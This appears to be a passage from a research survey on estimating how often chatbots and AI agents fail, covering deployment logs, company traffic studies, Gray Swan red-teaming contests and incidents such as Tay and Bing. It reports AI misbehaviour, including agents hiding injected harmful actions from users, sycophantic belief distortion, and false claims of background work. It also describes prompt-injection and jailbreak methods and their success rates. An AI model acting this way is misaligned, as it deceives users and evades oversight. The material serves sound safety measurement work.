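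How researchers choose conversations can affect the failure rate even more than how they sort them. Xu and colleagues took openings from the demo and had a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 write the next reply without the safety filter. It replied unsafely to 1.8% of openings from conversations with no flagged messages and to 35.8% of openings in the hardest set. For the hardest set, the researchers chose openings from heavily flagged conversations where an automatic grader had also rated the original reply poorly, so the prompts were adversarially selected and came mostly from adversarial conversations. After retraining, the unsafe rate on this set fell to 0.2%. That figure is probably too low, because the same classifier identified unsafe replies for the training and graded the results.

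### How common adversarial use is

Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the BlenderBot 3 record, but that share reflects the circumstances of the launch. Before the release, Meta tested the chatbot with a small group recruited through advertisements. They held far fewer adversarial conversations and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta itself. After the press coverage, many people came to ask the chatbot what it thought of Mark Zuckerberg. Press coverage can therefore change the same model's failure rate from one week to the next.

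Two later collections, each with about a million conversations, cover more models over a longer period. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from conversations with 25 models on a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two. Neither service required an account.

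In WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers labelled 10.46% of users' messages toxic. Both flagged only 3.73%, but a manual check found that most of the messages flagged by just one were toxic. One of the two, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 6.05%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same tool flagged at least one message in 5.4% of conversations. Zheng and colleagues expect the true share to be higher, because they found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed.

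A toxic message is not necessarily an attack. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's tool found in WildChat, and someone who wants an erotic story may not be trying to make the chatbot fail. Copied jailbreak prompts are better evidence of that intent. Zhao and colleagues searched for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts that circulate online and found 9,845 uses, about 0.4% of all user messages. At most 1,300 of the 205,000 users (0.6%) sent them.

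These few users tried the prompts repeatedly. Only 211 people used the most common one, which sets up sexually explicit stories, but they sent it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each on average. It produced a toxic reply in 62% of cases. More people tried the better-known "Do Anything Now" prompt, but it worked only 16% of the time. All seven prompts together succeeded about 52% of the time, while the classifiers labelled 6.6% of the chatbot's replies toxic overall. The count excludes jailbreaks that people wrote themselves, so 0.4% is a minimum.

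LMSYS-Chat-1M can also be used to compare traffic with a test built from that traffic. Zheng and colleagues chose the five jailbreak conversations that looked most effective against each of ten models, then ran all 50 on several models. The table compares the results with the website's records. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Flagged replies on the 50 jailbreaks |
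|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |

The failure rate on the jailbreaks was between 22 and 27 times the rate in conversations for four of the models, but about 90 times for Llama 2. A conversion factor based on the other four would have predicted more than three times as many failures for Llama 2 on the website as there were.

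Comparing chatbots by their overall rate of flagged replies can mislead when their users differ. GPT-4 gave flagged replies in a larger share of its conversations than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, because its users sent flagged messages more than twice as often. For every 100 conversations with a flagged user message, GPT-4 had 30 with a flagged reply, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had 54.

The share of adversarial users can vary widely even on one website. Visitors sent flagged messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model, ten times the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo. People may have sought out a model that seldom refused, or a few people may have sent many prompts automatically. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some groups of near-identical messages elsewhere in the collection were submitted automatically, and they did not remove duplicates from these counts.

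None of these shares is a good estimate for a commercial chatbot today. WildChat's chatbot was hosted on a site popular with programmers, and people shared the link on Reddit. WildChat warns that anonymity may have attracted conversations that users would avoid on a service that required registration. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share, OpenAI's tool flagged 0.16% of user messages. That is about a fortieth of the share in WildChat, presumably because people don't share conversations that embarrass them.

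### Company estimates of rare conversations

The companies that run the largest chatbots can study much broader traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
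| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures estimate how much weight a group of hard conversations has in the overall average, not how often ChatGPT responded badly in them. The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one worrying message in a week is enough to count a user. In the suicide row, the estimate for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the estimate for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

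Even a small share of a very large user base is a lot of people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and 0.15% of them would be 1.2 million people. Few of those people are adversarial users in any sense, but a company that wants to know how its chatbot responds to them has to search for them almost as it would for attackers.

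OpenAI acknowledges that searching for something this rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 messages in 100,000 show suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other messages, or about 50. The company would count about 95 messages instead of 50, and more than half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

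OpenAI also compared an October update of GPT-5 with the August version, in user traffic and on hard test conversations. OpenAI's announcement gives failure rates for the tests but only the size of the improvement for user traffic.

| Subject | Failure rate on the test | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
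| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement each time. Their estimate of its size was close for suicide and self-harm but too high for the other two subjects. Without the actual rates of bad answers in traffic, readers can't tell how many people still got one. A fall of 65% could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. Even a published rate would depend a good deal on who graded the answers, because the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

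Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often the chatbot might fail in less obvious ways, by distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions. A filter removed purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Software summarised the patterns so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

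Anthropic puts the risk of severely distorted beliefs at about one conversation in 1,300, and of severely distorted actions at one in 6,000. Mild cases occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations, so the failure rate depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count as a failure. It also depends on the subject, at roughly 9.5% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and near zero for those about software. These figures cover conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or actions, and the researchers could seldom confirm that they did.

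User ratings were a misleading guide to these cases. Among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average, probably because people like to hear that they are right. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's moral judgements or sent messages it had written, and some of them expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings.

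The share of rated Claude conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly for reasons other than Claude getting worse. Anthropic points out that better models get fewer complaints about basic mistakes, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings even if nothing else changed. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters with a chatbot.

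### Searching traffic for unknown failures

All of these counts begin with a definition of the failure, but a company also needs to find failures that nobody has thought to define. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for them using changes in users' mood. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged. They then consider whether ChatGPT caused the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases.

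Some of the failures would be hard to catch with a test. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed so, and the user lost data. The error became apparent only when the user came back to complain. A third user got eight replies in a row that ended with the same follow-up question, though each reply was harmless on its own.

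Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Selecting these conversations makes the search for violations more efficient, but it can still miss most of them. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Only about a tenth of all violations would be in the selected conversations. Mood can also worsen for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as bad news from a hospital.

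The method reproduced differences between models that OpenAI already knew about, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. This is reasonable evidence that the models reading the conversations detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they detect unknown failures, because there is no existing list of those to compare with. Sheahan also tested the method on conversations that human experts had labelled, with problem cases overrepresented, and found that more capable models were better at detecting failures while avoiding false alarms.

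The biggest gap is failures that please the user. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes found problems users hadn't noticed, but the models looked only at conversations where the user's mood had declined. A user whose conspiracy theory Claude enthusiastically confirmed would probably leave in a better mood. To find such cases, a company has to look for a specific pattern, as Sharma and colleagues did, or have graders read a random sample of conversations regardless of mood.

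### Failures and users outside the record

A grader can judge only what is in the conversation. If a user copies an invented court case into a legal filing and never returns, the conversation still looks successful in the record. Some dangers become visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a user hints at harmful intent in one chat and makes an ordinary-looking request in another. A grader who saw only the second chat would rate it safe. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time because of privacy limits, so their rates can't include harm that builds up over weeks.

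Every record also leaves some people out. BlenderBot 3 users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the public data. OpenAI's search for unknown failures covers only users whose settings allow the company to use their conversations, and Anthropic's study covers only consumers. Nobody outside the companies knows how the missing conversations differ. People with something embarrassing or illegal to ask have more reason to opt out, which would make the recorded failure rate too low, but so do careful professionals with routine requests, whose absence would make it too high.

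Outsiders can check very little of this. Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations with users' feedback, so anyone can sort them again using a threshold other than 5%. Outsiders can't check the finding that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning, and publishing those conversations would be indefensible. A company could still publish its grading instructions, the number of conversations it graded, and separate failure rates for ordinary and difficult traffic, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3. It could also let independent clinicians confidentially grade a random sample, which would test the figures without exposing users.

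## Studies in which people try to make chatbots fail

Every entrant in a red-teaming contest is trying to cause a failure, so researchers don't have to infer this from the wording, as they do when they study records of deployed chatbots. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran what was then the largest public contest of this kind from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

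Entrants attacked agents in 44 invented workplaces. The agents ran on 22 language models and had simulated tools. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and a rule against showing one patient's record to another, and the entrant had to obtain someone else's record. Another agent sold insulin, which by law could cost no more than $35 a vial, and the entrant had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, which were awarded for the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a target. Automated graders ruled first, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

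### How 3% and 100% can both be true

In the contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model still broke its rules repeatedly on every target behaviour. The contest produced three success rates, each with a different unit.

| Unit | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.4% | How often does a single try by an entrant work? |
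| One user session | 12.7% on average | How often does a session with an agent produce a violation? |
| One target behaviour in one model | 100% | Can determined people get this model to break this rule? |

If entrants had spread their attempts evenly over the 968 combinations of model and scenario, each combination would have received about 1,860 attempts and produced about 64 successes. Entrants could therefore succeed against every target even though only a small share of attempts worked.

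A hospital deciding whether to let an agent handle patient records needs the 100% figure, because a thief will keep trying and needs only one success. A security team deciding how soon to suspend a suspicious account needs the rate per attempt, because an average of 29 tries per success gives the team some time to notice. Neither figure measures how often the agent would leak a record by accident, since nobody in the contest was using it for ordinary tasks such as booking an appointment.

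The 3.4% also depends on the contest's rules. Prizes for the total number of successes raise the rate by encouraging entrants to repeat an attack that works, while prizes for being first lower it by drawing entrants to targets that nobody has broken. Appeals probably raise it slightly, since entrants have a reason to contest a ruling only when it goes against them. The 100% is less sensitive to these rules because it requires only one valid success per target.

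### The 2026 results on hidden instructions

A later contest on the same platform covered only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach the agent through an email or other material rather than directly from the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages, while the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

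Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to get one of 13 models to fail, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus failed in 13.

The requirement to hide the attack affects the comparison between Gemini and Opus. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about half of those. The published rates imply that Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and met the other conditions in about a quarter of those. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus, but the ratio would be only about eight if taking the harmful action were enough to count as a success.

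Opus's failures were also concentrated in a few scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have produced at least one success, but only 13 did. Entrants may have neglected some scenarios, which would explain part of the difference, but others were probably much harder to break.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its own analysis, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI notes that no model withstood the contest and that the sharp differences between models did not consistently follow their general ability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack. It also argues that contests fill a gap left by fixed tests, which don't adapt as real attackers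 do. CAISI staff contributed to the analysis and are among the paper's authors, so this is not an independent check of the results.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, warns that even a 0.5% success rate is serious, because an agent may read thousands of outside items a day. But the 0.5% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most items aren't attacks. If an agent reads 2,000 items a day, and one in 10,000 carries an attack as good as an entrant's, it would be hijacked about once in 1,000 days. A company with 10,000 such agents would see about ten hijackings a day, so the warning is more relevant to the company than to a single user.

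Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, advantages that real attackers seldom have. "Upper bound" is too strong in one respect, though, because a more skilled attacker, or one with more than three weeks, might succeed more often.

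### Why deliberate probing finds more failures

The share of BlenderBot 3's replies that were inappropriate was about four times as high in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but that comparison can't show which habits of adversarial users made the difference. Contests and related tests provide some evidence on this.

Attackers look for faults where they suspect a chatbot is weak, while ordinary users may never encounter its worst fault. An attacker who knows where a system is weak can therefore succeed far more often than the average rate suggests. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Success also depended on the route of attack in the 2025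 contest, where the average success rate per session was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

Attackers also find more failures by trying many inputs. After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most approached 100% with ten. All these attacks had worked before, so they were much stronger than anything a curious user is likely to type. But they also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

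Someone who reads a refusal can adjust the next attempt, but evidence that this raises the success rate is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. But in their own contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the entrants as a group did not get steadily better. For several models, successful attacks came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found an effective attack and reused it. New scenarios and less experienced entrants may have masked improvement by individuals.

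Long conversations may also make failures more likely, but the 2026 contest couldn't test this because it gave each attack only one turn. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models in simulated customer service conversations, with a language model playing the customer. In most of the six settings, scores peaked around the fifth turn, after the chatbot had collected the necessary details, and had dropped by the fifteenth. In property services, the average score fell from about 63 to 57 out of 100 between the tenth turn and the fifteenth. Part of this drop may occur because easy cases tend to end early, leaving harder ones in the later turns. If length itself causes errors, an attacker can benefit by keeping the conversation going.

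Finally, people can share attacks that work. In the 2025 contest, a single template in which the attacker changes only the request worked for 45% to 58% of the target behaviours in three older Gemini models. In the later contest, one person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. This is evidence of reuse rather than sharing, but it suggests how widely a shared attack could work.

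Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred best, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. When attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, were tried on Opus, none succeeded. Timing can also affect success rates. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because entrants had already spent weeks learning what worked.

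### Repeated attempts on newer models

Gray Swan now repeats its contest on hidden instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week public challenge against agents in their released form. Developers also use attacks from the contests in their own tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

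OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the contests of early 2026 to test GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the target behaviours, was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of attacks that worked was probably lower than these figures. It would be as high as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol only if some behaviours occurred on every attempt and the rest never did. If all the behaviours were equally hard to cause, one attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time against Astra and 2.1% against Sol. The true rates probably lie between these extremes. Either way, Astra did much better than Sol on the same attacks.

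In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers' success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts. Some targets must therefore have been far harder to break than others, and a few extra attempts on the easy ones would account for much of the early rise.

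In OpenAI's jailbreak test for Astra, automated attackers hold multi-turn conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. To account for persistence, OpenAI reports the model's success rate for different "attacker budgets", meaning numbers of attempts. One unsafe answer in the series counts as a failure, so a larger budget can lower the score but not raise it. Readers can use the small-budget score for casual attackers and the large-budget score for determined ones, instead of relying on one average for both.

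OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This result is stronger evidence of robustness than a high score on old jailbreaks. The test leaves out the filters that surround the released model, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against ChatGPT itself. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

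The size of the improvement depends on the source of the attacks. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, the defending model's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which is an 18-fold drop in failures. The drop was roughly threefold in the test with Gray Swan's attacks. The tests' different units may explain some of the gap. But the internal attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. The Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how well Astra would resist new attackers.

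### How much applies to chatbots

The Gray Swan results come from agents, so the success rates don't transfer directly to a chatbot that only answers typed messages. Such a chatbot reads nothing that an outsider could have tampered with, so the 27.1% rate for indirect attacks doesn't apply. It also can't take actions such as buying a gun or changing a patient's file. The closest figure from the 2025 contest is for direct attacks seeking prohibited content, which succeeded at an average rate of 4.8% per session. But the models were playing invented roles with their own rules, so a general-purpose chatbot might do better or worse.

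More recent results show the same contrast between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those made through tools and outside content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal tests imply failure rates that are very low for both kinds of attack, but about 20 times as high for indirect attacks (0.21%) as for direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions (0.01%).

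The mechanisms carry over from agents to chatbots better than the failure rates do, because people can aim at weak points, try again and share their successes whether or not the model has tools. The distinction between the two is also fading, since many chatbots can now search the web, read files and connect to a user's email, and doing so exposes them to some of an agent's risks.

In an indirect attack, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user may only ask the chatbot to summarize their inbox, but one of the emails in it came from the attacker. A company that sorts conversations by the user's intent would count the resulting failure toward the rate for ordinary users, even though someone caused it deliberately.

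### Changing the user's intent

Researchers can measure how much users' intent matters by testing one system with different kinds of users. NIST's ARIA pilot does this with its television chatbot, but the red teamers and field testers also have different tasks, so a difference in violation rates between the two groups might not come from intent.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, audits chatbots by asking them about false claims in neutral, leading and malicious prompts. The subject can stay the same while the user's apparent intent varies. The overall failure rate depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt, so the results are most useful when reported separately for each kind.

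Intent can also vary by degree. Shi and colleagues simulated customers at three levels of pressure. The mildest were friendly and wanted something the chatbot could provide. The middle group had complications, such as an unpaid bill, or criticised the service calmly. The most difficult were angry or had an emergency. As the pressure rose, the chatbots followed the company's procedures less well and broke the required output format more often, but their ratings for conversational quality hardly changed.

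The gap between stronger and weaker models also widened under pressure. A company that tests only with friendly customers could therefore conclude that a cheaper model is good enough, and discover the difference only when customers complain. However, the groups differed in their requests as well as their behavior. A safety hazard may call for a more complicated procedure than a routine payment question, even if the customer is calm. To isolate the effect of anger, the researchers would need to give the same request to a calm customer and an angry one.

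Some pressure comes from people who are not trying to make the system fail. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested models that build software agents for a simulated business client. In the part they call red teaming, the client is an ordinary user who may be impatient, question the work without reason or ask for a shortcut. A script makes the client apply six kinds of pressure, each aimed at a particular safeguard.

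The script included 40 combinations of task and pressure. Of these, 31 occurred, and the researchers could score 24. Each of the seven tasks had at least one violation, and the highest refusal rate was 67%. The models mostly resisted when the client openly pushed back, but gave in every time the client tried to get them to drop validation, the checks on whether the work is correct. In one run, a single failure breached four safeguards.

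The exact rates mean little because there were fewer than four scorable cases per task on average. The consistent failure to protect validation is more informative, because busy people do ask colleagues to skip checks. These clients would affect the system as adversarial users do, but they want the finished software to work, so they don't fit the usual definition and a company that looks only for attackers in its traffic would overlook them.

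### When attack success rates can be compared

The Gray Swan results give an "attack success rate" of 8.5% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, but the figure measures different things. For Gemini, it is the share of individual attempts by contest entrants that worked. For Astra, it is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts with selected attacks works. If each attempt on Gemini had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 15 attempts would work 74% of the time. The two models are therefore very unlikely to be equally easy to break.

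Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons have this fault. They say a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the researchers measured each quantity validly. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

In one published comparison, a new jailbreaking method succeeded 89% of the time and an established method 31%. The new method's developers generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the established method got only one answer per request. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will work 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

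Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a request works without any jailbreaking method. They used 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, in which Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, had complied with 31% on the first try. When they sent each unaltered request 50 times, with settings that made the answers highly random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that repeated attempts accounted for much of the jailbreaking methods' success.

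Some of those requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. If a chatbot answers many such requests, the high success rate may mean only that its responses were reasonable.

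A grader can distort a comparison between two chatbots even when it is equally accurate on both. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each chatbot, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it tends to miss real failures in one chatbot and raise false alarms about the other. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the first chatbot looks clearly safer although attacks succeed equally often against both.

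The two contests' success rates, 3.4% and 3.2% per attempt, do not show whether models improved, because the models, scenarios, entrants and definition of success all changed. In the later contest, entrants also chose which attempts to submit for grading, and attempts they did not submit counted as failures. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded, so the rate per submission was four times the rate per attempt.

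Red teamers can still show that a particular failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming serves as an "existence proof", and they criticize comparisons of rates. If the medical clerk reveals another patient's record once, its rule doesn't reliably protect patients, whether the leak took one attempt or 10,000. The developer can study that conversation and fix the fault without knowing how common it is.

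To confirm that a failure is genuine, someone must check that the request was forbidden and that the answer provided what the attacker wanted. It also helps to know how reliably the attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time is still serious because the attacker can repeat it.

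But knowing that a model can fail does little to help a buyer choose between models when all of them have failed. The buyer needs failure rates from the same contest, with the same scenarios and graders. The 2026 contest comes fairly close to a fair comparison, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and attacks did not have clearly higher success rates on the models with more attackers. The ranking still depended partly on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the live contest, but when the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate both times, at 0.5% in the contest and 2.5% in the rerun, which makes its lead more convincing than Gemini's last place.

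## Public incidents and the companies' explanations

When a chatbot's failure becomes public through a screenshot or a news story instead of a contest, the user's intention is often unclear, and the company has a reason to say the user provoked it. That explanation usually claims both that people set out to make the chatbot fail and that other people would rarely see such a failure. Either claim can be true without the other, because an attacker may expose a fault that ordinary users meet every day, and a failure that nobody provoked may still be very rare.

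### Tay and the coordinated attack

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours pranksters had started offensive conversations with Tay, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Many of the pranksters came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

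Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. In the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was.

Microsoft's explanation of the cause holds up well, but it is a weaker defence of the product. Tay learned from strangers and posted in public, so a small group could change what everybody else saw. The total of 96,000 tweets doesn't give a failure rate without a count of the offensive ones. Even with that count, the rate would describe a day of heavy attack rather than how Tay behaved with people who wanted to chat.

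### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft tested its next famous chatbot, Bing's, more thoroughly. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, without added safeguards in the late summer of 2022. Experts then red teamed the finished product in several rounds, and other testers looked for weaknesses without acting as attackers. Microsoft opened a limited preview in February 2023.

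*Bing Unbound* collects strange answers that reporters soon got from the chatbot. When a reporter from The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams. A New York Times reporter discussed psychology with it and asked about its inner desires. It told him that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other.

A week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into an unintended tone. Microsoft suggested that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

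There is better evidence that long conversations cause these failures than that provocation does. A model can lose track of the question even when the user is polite, and later experiments on long conversations found large drops in performance with cooperative simulated users. The reporters were certainly probing, but they asked about the chatbot's desires and did not ask it to break up a marriage.

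Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply. It wrote in the announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Those long chats account for a larger share of messages. If each had 50 messages and the other 99% of chats averaged six, the long ones would contain about 8% of all messages.

Many users wanted the longer chats back, partly to search more effectively, so some long sessions had a practical purpose. Microsoft conceded that such long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", so its explanation does describe a gap in the tests. The claim that most users wouldn't encounter the problem is also plausible, but Microsoft gave no failure rate for long or short chats. In the same week, 71% of testers gave Bing's answers a thumbs-up, so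 approval ratings would not have revealed the problem.

### Google's unusual searches

Google had more evidence from ordinary use before it launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the usual search links. Google's *AI Overviews* lists red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical searches, and trials on a proportion of real search traffic. After the feature reached everyone in the United States in May 2024, people shared summaries that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google first called these "isolated examples" (9to5Google, 2024).

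In its fuller explanation, Google pointed to millions of people making novel searches, and to nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous advice about depression and smoking while pregnant.

Google's explanation that the errors came from unusual searches holds for the advice about eating rocks. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and one of the few websites to discuss the question had republished a piece of satire. The explanation is less convincing for the glue advice, which came from a joke on a discussion forum, because cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary cooking problem. Google responded by restricting satire and forum content across whole classes of query, which suggests that the fault was broader than a few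 silly searches.

Unusual searches can also add up to a large problem, even if a company is right that each one is rare. If a million different questions each come up once a day, none of them will appear on a list of common searches, but together they make a million searches a day.

Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This rate covers harmful or obscene summaries, not all wrong ones, and presumably counts each unique query once, however many people type it. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews were as accurate in its tests as featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from web pages.

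A 2026 case involving the same product began with a measurement instead of a screenshot. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, commissioned by The New York Times, found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time. An error rate of 10% is at least 700,000 times Google's figure for policy violations. Both figures could be right, because a wrong date is an error but doesn't violate a content policy.

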